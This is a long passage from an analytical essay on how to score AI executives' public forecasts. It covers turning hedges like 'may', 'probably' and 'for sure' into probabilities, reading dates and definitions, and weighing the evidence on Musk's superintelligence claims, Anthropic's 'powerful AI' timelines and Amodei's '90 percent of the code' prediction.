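A more obvious worry is that hindsight influenced the readers' probabilities. They read eleven of the documents years after the forecast period and may have known what happened. If that knowledge had affected their probabilities, those forecasts should look more accurate than the ones in the three Stratfor documents from 2011, which people read near the start of that year. The comparable older Stratfor documents looked slightly less accurate, with a mean error of 0.38 against 0.31 for the 2011 documents. This is reassuring but not strong evidence, because the two groups contained different forecasts and Stratfor may have forecast 2011 unusually well. Lehner and colleagues don't treat it as a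 general result, and they advise including some readers who know little about the subject.

Even a careful panel cannot recover a belief that the speaker's words concealed. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) describe an example in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success, but they told President Kennedy in a memo that it had "a fair chance". The memo's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. The invasion failed, so the Chiefs' private 30% gets a Brier score of 0.09. A panel that read the memo as Kennedy did, at say 60%, would give them 0.36, which is a reasonable score for the memo but not for the Chiefs' judgment.

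### What a verbal category costs

Friedman and colleagues also measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when words replace numbers. They used 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 questions about world politics in the Good Judgment Project, a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a verbal category, so that under ICD 203 both 62% and 78% became 67.5%, and then recalculated the Brier scores.

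| Categories | Average rise in Brier score, all forecasters | Average rise, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 203's seven bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three bands (low, moderate and high confidence) | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two bands ("we believe", "we judge") | 31.4% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their losses look very large partly because they had so little error initially, and a few questions raise the averages. Their median loss with two bands was 142%.

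Using the official table worsens scores for the group as a whole by less than 1%. When an executive uses a word that is in the table, the midpoint is good enough, and arguing over whether "likely" means 65% or 70% is mostly a waste of time. "I think" and "we believe" are much less informative, because we can often infer only that the speaker puts the chance above one half. Treating every such claim as 75% is the two-band system, which made scores nearly a third worse.

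These figures probably understate the loss for executives' forecasts. Friedman and colleagues knew each forecaster's number and could always choose the right category, while a scorer who has only the words can choose the wrong one. But the tournament's forecasts had an average horizon of 76 days, and fine distinctions may be less useful over several years.

Rounding improved the group's typical score in one case, when the researchers used seven equal bands and the log score. It moved the most extreme forecasts towards the middle of their band, which helped because ordinary forecasters who were nearly certain were wrong often enough to incur heavy penalties. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% made up 19% of the data, and the researchers changed them to 1% and 99% before calculating any log scores, to avoid infinite penalties. This is a useful precedent for scoring "for sure" as 99% rather than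 100%.

### Ranges and refusals

If a claim is too vague for a single probability, a scorer can calculate the score for a range of probabilities. Suppose "may" could mean anything from 10%, a speaker's best-case scenario, to 50%, the common survey answer. If the event doesn't happen, the Brier score is between 0.01 and 0.25, and the scorer publishes both numbers.

If every value in the range is equally plausible, the average of the possible scores is 0.103, so scoring only the midpoint, 30%, gives a result that is too low (0.09). For any range of width *w*, the average exceeds the midpoint's score by *w*²/12. The difference is only 0.005 for "likely" in ICD 203, so it matters mainly for vague words.

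When a hedge word could mean a range of probabilities, the scorer should use the same value for it across a speaker's whole record, because people use these words fairly consistently. Suppose an executive makes ten forecasts with "may", which could mean anything from 10% to 50%, and two come true. If the scorer uses one value throughout, her average Brier score is between 0.16 and 0.25. If the scorer can pick a new value for each forecast, an admirer can assign 50% to the two successes and 10% to the eight failures, for an average of 0.06, while a critic can do the reverse and get 0.36.

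We often can't rank forecasters when one's score is a range. A rival who said 40% and was also wrong scores 0.16, which is inside the range of 0.01 to 0.25, so we can't tell which forecaster did better.

Refusing to score a hedged claim has good precedents. Kent declined to give "possible" a number, and the US intelligence agencies did something similar in their 2007 estimate on Iran. According to its explanatory notes, reproduced by cyberwar.nl (2012), they reserved "might" and "may" for cases where analysts could not assess the likelihood. If Musk was using "may" in that way, any number for 2025 would have no basis.

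But executives don't publish explanatory notes, and if a scorer refuses to score claims with "may", an executive who says "may" before every doubtful forecast and "will" before every safe one would end up with a record made entirely of safe ones. A scorer who refuses some claims should at least publish how many she refused for each speaker. She may not need to refuse many. Lehner's readers could leave any event blank and rarely did, although intelligence documents probably contain more "likely" and less "may" than a conference interview.

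### Musk's "may" and "for sure"

The table gives the scores for Musk's 2025 statement under two readings of each phrase. The readings of "for sure" are the two ends of ICD 203's top band.

| Forecast | Reading | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens (bits) | Log score if it does not (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "May" happen in 2025 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 3.32 | 0.15 |
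| "May" happen in 2025 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2026 "for sure" | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 4.32 |
| 2026 "for sure" | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 6.64 |

The log score penalizes a miss by 4.3 bits at 95% and 6.6 bits at 99%. The 2.3-bit difference is more than twice the whole penalty for answering 50%. The Brier score for the same miss rises only from 0.90 to 0.98, because it depends on the distance between forecast and outcome, and 95% and 99% are almost equally far from zero. The log score depends on the probability the speaker left for what actually happened, which is five times as large with a 95% forecast (5%) as with a 99% forecast (1%).

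The coder's reading of "may" matters more than the reading of "for sure" under the Brier score, but less under the log score. If superintelligence doesn't arrive, reading "may" as 50% instead of 10% adds 0.24 to the Brier score, three times the effect of the choice about "for sure", but only 0.85 bits to the log score.

Musk's forecast for 2026 applied only if superintelligence didn't arrive in 2025. It didn't, so the forecast became unconditional. Scoring the two years separately doesn't penalize him twice for the same mistake, at least on the log score. If "may" means 10% and "for sure" means 95%, he gave a 4.5% chance that superintelligence would arrive in neither year. If it doesn't, the penalty for that combined forecast is 4.47 bits, the sum of the penalties for the two years.

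Coders should work from a transcript rather than a summary. Founderboat's *Elon Musk CEO Tesla / SpaceX / xAI* (2025), a summary of the talk, which it dates to 17 June, puts a different sentence in quotation marks, saying superintelligence "could arrive as soon as 2025 or 2026". A reader who saw only the summary might give 2026 a probability of 30%. The Chinese transcript in Roger's Note's *Elon Musk:數位超級智慧、多行星生命、如何發揮作用* (2025) supports the stronger wording, that superintelligence would certainly arrive the following year.

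### Has it happened?

"Next year" ends on 31 December 2026, and in early December the forecast was still open. Musk's own statements don't settle it, though he seemed to have given up on 2026. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a 31 August post in which he expected AI to do anything digital at a superhuman level "by the end of next year", meaning 2027. Three weeks later, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026) reported that he expected AI to surpass people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest.

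Then on 22 November Musk replied to someone on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived." *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a forum repost of a Ticker News item, quotes the reply and reports that Musk also used the phrase "Welcome to the singularity" about a safety improvement in Tesla's self-driving software. He may have changed his mind since September, as AI was advancing quickly, but a phrase he also applies to driving software is poor evidence that he had checked his own definition.

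A scorer shouldn't let speakers resolve their own forecasts in any case. Marcus isn't a neutral judge either, since he is a long-standing critic of the AI industry who has twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars that such predictions would fail. In September he argued that machines still struggled with many things smart people can do, such as not making things up, and that the best people could still write prize-worthy novels.

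If "smarter than any human at anything" means better than the best person at every intellectual task, Musk's forecast looks likely to fail. If it only means better than everyone at a wide range of hard problems, he could claim a success. The choice of definition matters far more than the choice between 95% and 99%, since his penalty for a successful forecast would be less than a tenth of a bit at either probability.

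### What "probably" was worth

Musk had been more cautious the year before. In April 2024, he told an interviewer he guessed AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). jessicata recorded a similar claim from 2024, that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year", and graded it mostly false, but noted that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to evaluate.

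In the official table, "probably" means 55% to 80%. If the forecast fails, the midpoint of 67.5% gives a Brier score of 0.46 and a log score of 1.62 bits. Across the range, the Brier score runs from 0.30 to 0.64 and the log score from 1.15 to 2.32 bits. Even the highest of these log scores is about half the score for a failed "for sure" at 95%.

The 2024 claim also helps us interpret the "may" of 2025. In April 2024 Musk thought AI would probably overtake any single human by about the end of 2025. In June 2025 he said only that superintelligence "may" arrive that year. His two definitions differ a little, but if he meant roughly the same thing, "may" expressed less confidence than "probably". That is a reason not to read "may" as much more than 50%, but it doesn't help us choose between 50% and 10%.

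### Whose number is it?

One can fairly object that scoring Musk's claim as 67.5% attributes to him a number he never gave, and that he may have avoided numbers because he didn't have one in mind. Lehner and colleagues heard this argument from people who write forecasts professionally, many of whom thought numbers suggested an artificial precision that would mislead readers.

The usual reply is that judging a claim simply right or wrong also assumes a probability. If a critic counts the "probably" claim as one full error, that equals a Brier score of 1, which a forecaster can get only by being completely certain and wrong. The critic has therefore treated "probably" as 100%, whereas using the official table would reduce the penalty to 0.46. Counting errors also penalizes a failed "probably" as much as a failed "for sure", which ignores the only information Musk gave about his confidence.

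I don't see how anyone who tallies a speaker's hits and misses can rebut this reply, but it doesn't apply to every verdict.

Musk's hedged forecast needs a probability only when someone uses the outcome to judge him as a forecaster. Saying that superintelligence did not arrive in 2025 doesn't require one, because that is a claim about the world rather than his judgment. jessicata's "mostly false" can be read as simply saying that it did not arrive.

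The objection still has some force, because 67.5% looks like a measurement in a way that a bare "wrong" doesn't. A scorer can deal with much of this by writing "The official table puts 'probably' at 55% to 80%" instead of "Musk gave it a 67.5% chance", which attributes to Musk a number he didn't give.

The coder can also ask the speaker before the deadline what probability he meant, and should then use his number instead of her own. She should not use a number he gives afterwards, because Lehner and colleagues expect forecasters to remember a phrase like "fair chance" as a low probability if the event didn't happen and a high one if it did.

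## Reading dates: "as early as", "within" and "in three to six months"

After choosing a probability, a scorer still has to decide which date it applies to. Software estimates can be ambiguous in the same way. In *The world is probabilistic and skewed*, a talk on software projects, Jørgensen pointed out that a developer's single figure might be a best case, a most likely value or a median, or might include a safety margin. He thinks a single figure is fine if the developer explains which one it is. Executives seldom explain what their dates mean, but their wording usually narrows the options.

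| Wording | What the date is | Default reading |
|---|---|---|
| Robots could be on sale *as early as* 2028 | Earliest plausible date | 10% chance by the end of 2028 |
| Robots will be on sale *around* 2028 | Central date (median) | 50% chance by the middle of 2028 |
| Robots will be on sale *within* two years | Latest date | 95% chance by the end of the two years |
| Robots will be on sale *in three to six months* | Central range | 25% chance by three months, 75% by six |

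These defaults are assumptions. The 10% comes from the experiments on "possible", and the 95% comes from "will", not from "within". If the executive says robots *may* be on sale within two years, the deadline stays the same but the probability drops to whatever the scorer uses for "may".

"By 2028" can mean before the year starts or before it ends, so a charitable scorer can allow an extra twelve months. A period such as "six months" should run from the day the executive spoke, which may be weeks before the interview came out.

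### Turning a phrase into a distribution

To compare an executive who says "in three to six months" with one who says "by Christmas", a scorer needs the probability each gave to the same date. That requires a distribution over dates, but a single phrase gives only one or two points on it, so the scorer has to assume the rest.

The distribution should be lopsided, because an event can happen far later than expected but can't happen before the forecast. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) gives an extreme example. Napoleon expected to win his war in Russia in 20 to 30 days and took food for about 30, but he returned five months later.

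The lognormal is a convenient lopsided curve, under which a forecast event is as likely to take more than twice the median time as less than half of it. For "three to six months", the median is the square root of 3 × 6, or about 4.2 months. The scorer must then decide how much of the probability lies inside the range.

| Probability inside the range | By 3 months | By 6 months | By 12 months | Brier score if it hasn't happened by 6 months |
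|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 95% | Over 99% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 98% | 0.56 |
| 35% | 33% | 67% | 91% | 0.45 |

The 50% row is the best default, because people don't trust their own ranges much, and an executive's offhand range probably deserves no more than 50% confidence. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes a study in which Teigen and Jørgensen asked people for ranges that would contain an unknown quantity, such as the population of Spain, with a stated confidence such as 90%. The paper reports that they later gave their own ranges a much lower chance of being right, such as 50%.

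The 35% row comes from a rule of thumb in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. The rule widens a guessed range into one that is treated as having a 50% chance of containing the answer. It keeps the middle of the range and raises the ratio between the middle and each end to the power 1.5. In the post's example, a guess of 20,000 to 100,000 for the career passing yardage of the American football player Tom Brady becomes 13,000 to 150,000. The same rule turns three to six months into about 2.5 to 7.1 months.

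Stretching the range turns Napoleon's forecast of 20 to 30 days into 18 to 33, which still gives a war of five months or more a chance of only about 3 in 100,000. A lognormal curve also assumes that the event happens eventually, but Napoleon never won. A scorer can allow for this by setting aside a fixed chance that the event never happens. If that chance is 10%, the default probability for six months falls from 75% to about 68%.

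Amodei's forecast about code combined "I think" with "three to six months". As with Altman's "I think" and "probably", a scorer shouldn't multiply the two hedges, and can use the 67% or 75% that the range alone gives.

When an executive says "we'll be there in three to six months", the forecast should count as correct if the milestone has arrived by the end of the sixth month. A very strict scorer could call arrival in the second month a miss, but "there" describes a state that normally lasts.

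An executive who says "within two years" gives no probability for any earlier date. Suppose the executive gives a 95% chance that robots will be on sale within two years. If the chance that they go on sale in a given month, if they aren't already on sale, is constant, the chance that they are on sale within one year is 78%. If the probability is spread evenly over the two years, it is 48%. Neither assumption suits AI especially well, since a milestone usually becomes more likely as the technology improves. It is safest to score a claim only at the dates the speaker named, and to use estimates for other dates only for comparisons that can't be made otherwise.

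### How AI Impacts coded the MIRI dataset

Researchers ran into these problems when they tried to compare sixty years of predictions about human-level AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, commissioned a collection of 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a timeline. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reduced each timeline to a single "median" year.

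When Armstrong coded the predictions, he used the midpoint of a range, rounded down, or the stated year if someone gave it a 50% chance. If a prediction contained only one date, he used that date, even when the prediction concerned partial AI or superintelligence. He had to make judgement calls on phrases such as "within thirty years" and "during this century", because they could describe either a range or an end date. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he released a copy of the data without his medians and invited others to code it themselves, asking them to choose their criteria in advance.

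The research group AI Impacts took up the data and in 2015 published a version with two dates instead of one. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* defines them as follows:

- The minimum probable year (minPY) is the earliest year by which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not.
- The maximum improbable year (maxIY) is the latest year by which a statement implies that AI is less likely than not.

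A statement can have a minPY, a maxIY or both. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gets 2045 for both. "AI will not be here by 2080" gets a maxIY of 2080 but no minPY, because the speaker may think AI is just as unlikely in 2090.

The two methods differ most on "within". Suppose one person said in 2015 that AI would come *in* about 100 years, and another that it would come *within* about 100 years. Armstrong and Sotala's method can put the first at 2115 and the second at 2065, the midpoint of a range from 2015 to 2115. AI Impacts doubted that people using the two phrases mean dates 50 years apart. Its rules give both statements a minPY of 2115, but give a maxIY only to "in about 100 years".

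Because of this caution, the minPY can be much too late. Someone who says AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 gets a minPY of 3000, though they may expect it this century. The minPY can also depend on what the interviewer asks. Someone who thinks AI is more likely than not by 2020, but is asked only about 2060, gets a minPY of 2060.

AI Impacts also cleaned the data, which cut it from 95 entries to 65. It removed duplicates, survey results that the original had listed as single predictions, repeat predictions by the same person less than ten years apart, entries that seemed to have been collected in a biased way, and some that weren't about general AI. It also added a few missing predictions.

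| Measure | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sotala's "median", original data | 2030 | 2040 |
| Armstrong and Sotala's "median", cleaned data | 2030 | 2046 |
| maxIY | 2033 | 2067 |
| minPY | 2037 | 2067 |

The choice of reading moved the typical date by up to seven years, while the cleaning had no effect on it. The means are not very informative because a few extreme predictions dominate them. AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions* mentions one made in 2012 for the year 3012.

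Public statements also gave dates about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. AI Impacts had expected a gap because people with exciting views are more likely to announce them. The true gap may be larger, since survey answers are often medians, while a minPY can be later than the speaker's median. Scorers should therefore be hesitant to treat an executive's public dates as typical of the field.

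Publishing the spreadsheet also helped others find an error. Armstrong and Sotala had reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced this result to a misread column, which recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Armstrong and Sotala agreed this was a mistake.

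### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines it as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and do anything a person can do through a computer, more skilfully than the most capable humans. It could also work alone for days or weeks, in millions of copies, at 10 to 100 times human speed. He and his company have since dated its arrival in several ways.

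| Date | Text | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei's essay | "could come as early as 2026", but might take "much longer" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's submission to the White House | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| March 2025 | The same submission | "will be built during this Administration" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's web post about the submission | "we expect" it "in late 2026 or early 2027" |
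| January 2026 | Amodei's second essay | "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or "considerably further out" |

In the web post, Anthropic introduced "we expect" with "As our CEO Dario Amodei writes in 'Machines of Loving Grace'". But the essay gives 2026 as an early possibility and never mentions 2027 as an arrival date, so Anthropic presented an earliest date as an expected one. The document that Anthropic (2025) sent to the government was more careful, using "could emerge" with the dates and referring readers to the essay for a fuller discussion.

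A scorer who copied the quotation from the post would attribute to Amodei a forecast he hadn't made. The essay, the submission and the post should be separate entries, with the company listed as the speaker for the last two.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei also introduced his dates with "As I wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*". The 2026 date in that earlier essay was roughly one to two years away when he gave it in October 2024. Fifteen months later he still put powerful AI one to two years away, which meant 2027 or early 2028. The second essay therefore makes a new forecast, which can't replace the old one.

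Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had written that such AI "will arrive within the next two years", which changed an early possibility into a deadline. Amodei had denied that it was "definitely coming" in one to two years and called it a "decent chance". If nothing arrives by the end of January 2028, Fortune's version, read as 95%, gets a Brier score of 0.90, while a "decent chance", read as 40%, gets 0.16. The Decoder kept both halves of his hedge in its headline on the 2024 essay, *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*, which continued with the caveat that it could take much longer.

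### What would count, and by when

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to make Anthropic's forecast checkable in a late 2025 post for Redwood Research. He inferred from Amodei's definition that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

- Automate AI research and development fully or almost fully, so that progress without human help is at least as fast as progress with human labour.
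- Do almost all the research work that people could do remotely at any given company, in most of the relevant fields.
- Automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though not necessarily all at once, because there might not be enough computing power.

Greenblatt would call the forecast clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He would normally take "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year, but he extended it to the first half to be charitable.

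He doesn't settle what happens if AI can do only one of the three. But he singles out AI research as the minimum that Anthropic's forecast clearly implies, and as relatively easy for employees of AI companies to judge. A scorer who needs a single test should use AI research, and should state that choice before July.

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. He found it harder to say what chance Anthropic gave it. He thought "we expect" suggested more than 50% and "could" suggested a substantial chance, perhaps more than 25%. For the sake of argument, he assumed Anthropic's figure was about 50%.

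The promise that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration" helps to check these numbers. Greenblatt thought it implied perhaps an 80% chance by January 2029, and noted that this could fit with only 25% by early 2027. A lognormal curve that starts in March 2025 and passes through 25% at the end of June 2027 and 80% in January 2029 has its median in early 2028 and gives about an 8% chance by the end of 2026. With 50% by June 2027 instead, the chance by the end of 2026 is about 34%.

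This supports treating the essay's 2026 as roughly a 10th percentile. Treating it as a median gives too high a probability, even with Anthropic's stronger wording, if Amodei's views in 2024 were similar to the company's a few months later. In January 2026 he wrote that his confidence had increased over time, so his probability in 2024 was probably no higher.

The median reading does have a precedent in Armstrong's rules, which would code the essay as 2026 because that is its only arrival date. AI Impacts' rules would give it a maxIY of 2025 and no minPY, since "could come as early as 2026" does not imply that AI is more likely than not by any given year.

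| Forecast of powerful AI | Probability | Brier score if it arrives in time | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it arrives in time (bits) | Log score if it does not (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By the end of 2026** | | | | | |
| Amodei's essay, 2026 as 10th percentile | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 3.32 | 0.15 |
| Amodei's essay, 2026 as median | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **By the end of June 2027** | | | | | |
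| Anthropic, "could" | 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 | 2.00 | 0.42 |
| Anthropic, Greenblatt's working figure | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Anthropic, "we expect", at Wark's 80% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 2.32 |
| Greenblatt's own estimate | 6% | 0.88 | 0.00 | 4.06 | 0.09 |

If powerful AI doesn't arrive in 2026, the essay looks like an excellent forecast under the 10th-percentile reading but scores the same as a coin toss under the median reading. The scorer should choose a reading before the year ends. If powerful AI arrives in, say, 2028, the scorer would also have to decide how much partial credit to give.

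### Why both forecasts are still open in December 2026

In early December 2026, the essay's year had a few weeks left and Anthropic's forecast almost seven months. A scorer can mark a forecast with a "by" date correct as soon as it comes true, even years early, but can't mark it wrong until the deadline passes, even if failure looks clear before then.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, shows how this distorts a record. He simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. When he checked the results before all the deadlines had passed, events seemed to happen more often than the forecaster had predicted. He then examined 2,018 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Only 35 had deadlines still in the future, but including them raised the apparent frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points.

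The distortion could be much larger for executives, whose forecasts often run for years. Suppose an executive gives a 90% chance to each of ten milestones by 2030, and only three will arrive in time. If one arrives in 2026 and the scorer counts only settled claims, the executive's Brier score is 0.01 that year. In 2030 it will be 0.57. Lehmann recommends leaving out every forecast whose deadline hasn't passed, including those that have already come true. He suggests it would be even better for forecasters to give a probability for each year, so that a scorer can check the years that are over.

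The evidence so far covers only parts of Amodei's definition. In January 2026 he wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and AI has advanced quickly in mathematics since. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic held back in April, as capable of finding more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities in networks thought to be highly secure. But the definition requires such ability in most fields, and in anything a person can do through a computer. Later in 2026 Amodei wrote that the risks of AI "are clearly here", but that is not a claim that powerful AI has arrived.

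Greenblatt's post also sketches a timeline, with signs to look for, on which powerful AI would arrive in March 2027. AI could do virtually all research engineering by December 2026 and virtually all AI research by February. His own forecast for December was much more modest, with AI making engineers about 1.75 times as fast and typically handling tasks that take a person nearly a day. Comparing what companies report with both the timeline and his forecast is a good way to revise one's expectations for 2027. It can't resolve Anthropic's forecast, because Greenblatt chose the intermediate steps himself.

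Greenblatt warns that public evidence might lag because a company could build powerful AI before July 2027 and keep it for internal use, though he expects the delay to be short. A scorer should therefore wait until a later date, such as the end of 2027, and then judge only what existed by the end of June 2027.

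## Reading definitions: "AGI", "90 percent of the code" and "by some definitions"

Two scorers can agree on a forecast's deadline and on all the facts about AI on that date, yet disagree about whether the forecast came true because they define its terms differently. Suppose an executive predicted AGI by the end of 2026. One scorer takes AGI to mean a system that passes professional exams in most subjects, while the other takes it to mean a system that could replace almost any office worker. To make progress, they have to ask where each definition came from.

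A *stated definition* is one the speaker gives before anyone knows the outcome. Amodei's essay on powerful AI contains a long one, and Musk's "smarter than any human at anything" is a short one. People can still disagree about what a stated definition covers, as they do with Musk's, but they are interpreting the speaker's own words. A speaker who later changes the definition has made a new forecast, which doesn't replace the old one.

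A *borrowed definition* comes from someone other than the forecaster, usually an interviewer. The coder has to record the question along with the answer, because the answer may mean very little without it.

A *definition chosen after the event* is one the speaker gives only once the result is known. The speaker may be honest, since people leave out what seems obvious at the time, but by then they know which meaning would make the forecast right. If a word has three unrelated meanings, and the forecast has a 40% chance of coming true under each, a speaker who waits to choose has a 78% chance of finding at least one that makes the forecast right.

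An executive who predicts "AGI by some definitions" is relying on an *unnamed definition*. Taken literally, the prediction comes true as soon as AI meets the easiest definition in use. Suppose she gives a 95% chance that a system will pass exams by 2027, a 40% chance that one will do an office worker's job by then, and a 5% chance that one will be better than everyone at everything. If a system that meets a harder definition also meets the easier ones, "AGI by some definitions" has a 95% chance and "AGI by every definition" has a 5% chance.

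If the exam-passing system arrives, her log score is an excellent 0.07 bits, but the prediction was easy. The scorer should record her claim as a forecast about passing exams, so that she doesn't get credit for predicting AGI.

### Jensen Huang and the billion-dollar app

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that the arrival of AGI depends on how one defines it, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang says AGI has been now been 'achieved'*. That view is sensible, but no outcome could prove it wrong, so it isn't a forecast until somebody supplies a definition and Huang gives a date.

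In an interview released on 22 March 2026 (*Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Lex Fridman Podcast), Lex Fridman recalled Huang's view that the date of AGI depends on its definition, then offered a definition he called perhaps ridiculous. AGI would be a system that could essentially do Huang's job, meaning that it could start, grow and run a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Fridman asked whether this was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI."

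Fridman asked whether an AI system could run such a company. Huang said it was "possible" and explained, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He imagined an AI agent creating a simple app that a few billion people used for 50 cents before the business folded. He later put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero percent.

Huang used only part of Fridman's definition. He kept the billion dollars but dropped the requirement that the AI be able to do Huang's job, and he counted a business that soon folds, which most people wouldn't call a successful company. Fridman had also asked about a company worth more than a billion dollars, whereas two billion people paying 50 cents each would bring in a billion dollars of revenue.

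| Version of the definition | Huang's answer |
|---|---|
| An AI could create a short-lived app that takes in a billion dollars | "Possible" |
| An AI could start, grow and run a lasting company worth a billion dollars | Not given |
| A large number of AI agents could build Nvidia | "Zero percent" |

Huang's claim also became less certain. He began by saying that AGI had arrived, and ended by saying that a hit app was "not out of the question". If millions of agents make apps, one of them may get lucky, so Huang was describing a best case.

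TechSpot also saw a tension between the interview and Huang's remark on another podcast three days earlier that he would be "deeply alarmed" if engineers weren't spending enough on AI tools. TechSpot took this to imply that AI still needs much human guidance. But the remark is weak evidence about AGI, since an employer might want engineers to use AI heavily whether or not AI could run a company without them.

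A coder should record Huang's answer as a claim about the present, dated March 2026, and include Fridman's question with it. The claim is unsupported under the full definition, because Huang named no company that an AI had started and run. It is hard to refute under the trimmed definition, because he claimed only that such a thing was possible.

### What Amodei forecast about code

People have argued about Amodei's forecast for well over a year, even though "the code" looks much easier to define than AGI. He made the forecast on 10 March 2025, and the exact wording is in the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). When Michael Froman, the Council's president, asked what AI would do to jobs, Amodei turned to programming and said "we are not far from the world" in which AI writes 90 percent of the code, adding, "I think we'll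 be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

The first deadline was therefore 10 September 2025 and the second 10 March 2026. These dates are clear enough, but Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to measure it.

Amodei's forecast was probably about software in general, not only Anthropic's. He spoke of "the world" where AI writes "the code", and Froman had asked him about employment, not about Anthropic. When Amodei later defended the forecast, he cited other companies as well as his own, which he would hardly have needed to do if he had meant only Anthropic. He did introduce the forecast with "what we are finding", which might suggest that he was describing his own company, but people also say this about things they observe elsewhere.

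Scorers often treat "90 percent of the code" at Anthropic as the charitable reading. It probably is, because the staff have easy access to the company's models and strong reasons to use them. But building AI systems is less routine than building ordinary websites, so a firm that makes simple web apps might reach 90 percent sooner.

The measure could be any of these:

- **Lines generated** includes everything AI writes, even a script that someone runs once and deletes.
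- **Lines merged** includes only code that engineers accept into a shared codebase, where colleagues can use it or the company can release it.
- **Useful work** is the share of a programmer's job that AI does, however many lines that takes.

Amodei's next sentence counts against the last of these. He said the programmer would still have to specify what the software should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He also expected human productivity to rise as long as such tasks remained. So he was not forecasting that AI would do 90% of programmers' work, although a listener who had just heard a question about jobs could easily have thought he was.

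### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

When Amodei spoke, AI had only recently begun to write much of Anthropic's code. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses its own models, reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its programming tool Claude Code. To reach 90 percent by September, that share would have had to rise from a few percent in about seven months.

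In September 2025, as the deadline arrived, Amodei said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude". Only the top of that range meets the forecast. He added that people thought the forecast had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers.

Amodei was firmer in October, when he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that some people thought the prediction was wrong but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. "On many teams," Amodei answered, "not uniformly". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East left that qualification out of its headline, *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

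Greenblatt examined both remarks that month in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, he concluded that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but only about 50% across the company. With single-use scripts included, he thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, though hard to measure.

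His 50% was an outsider's estimate, but it fits the figure Anthropic published later, that Claude was writing more than 80% of merged code by May 2026. A straight line from a few percent in February 2025 to 80% in May 2026 passes through about 45% in October 2025. The real growth was surely not linear, but the share would have had to rise sharply to reach 90% by September 2025 and then fall back.

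Greenblatt had asked Anthropic to publish the share and describe how it measured it, and Anthropic did so in its 2026 account. In a footnote, it explains that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, whereas the 80% figure covers lines merged to production. Greenblatt and Amodei may therefore have had similar facts in mind but counted different things. But Anthropic gave this explanation more than a year after the forecast, so the definition was chosen after the event, even if it is what Amodei meant all along.

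Anthropic calls the 80% figure conservative. Its system misses some of Claude's code, and the remaining lines include some that other software generated automatically. Whether Claude's share reaches 90% can depend on whether those automatic lines are counted. If Claude wrote 82% of merged lines and half of the other 18% were automatic, then Claude wrote 82 of every 91 lines that came from Claude or a person, or about 90%.

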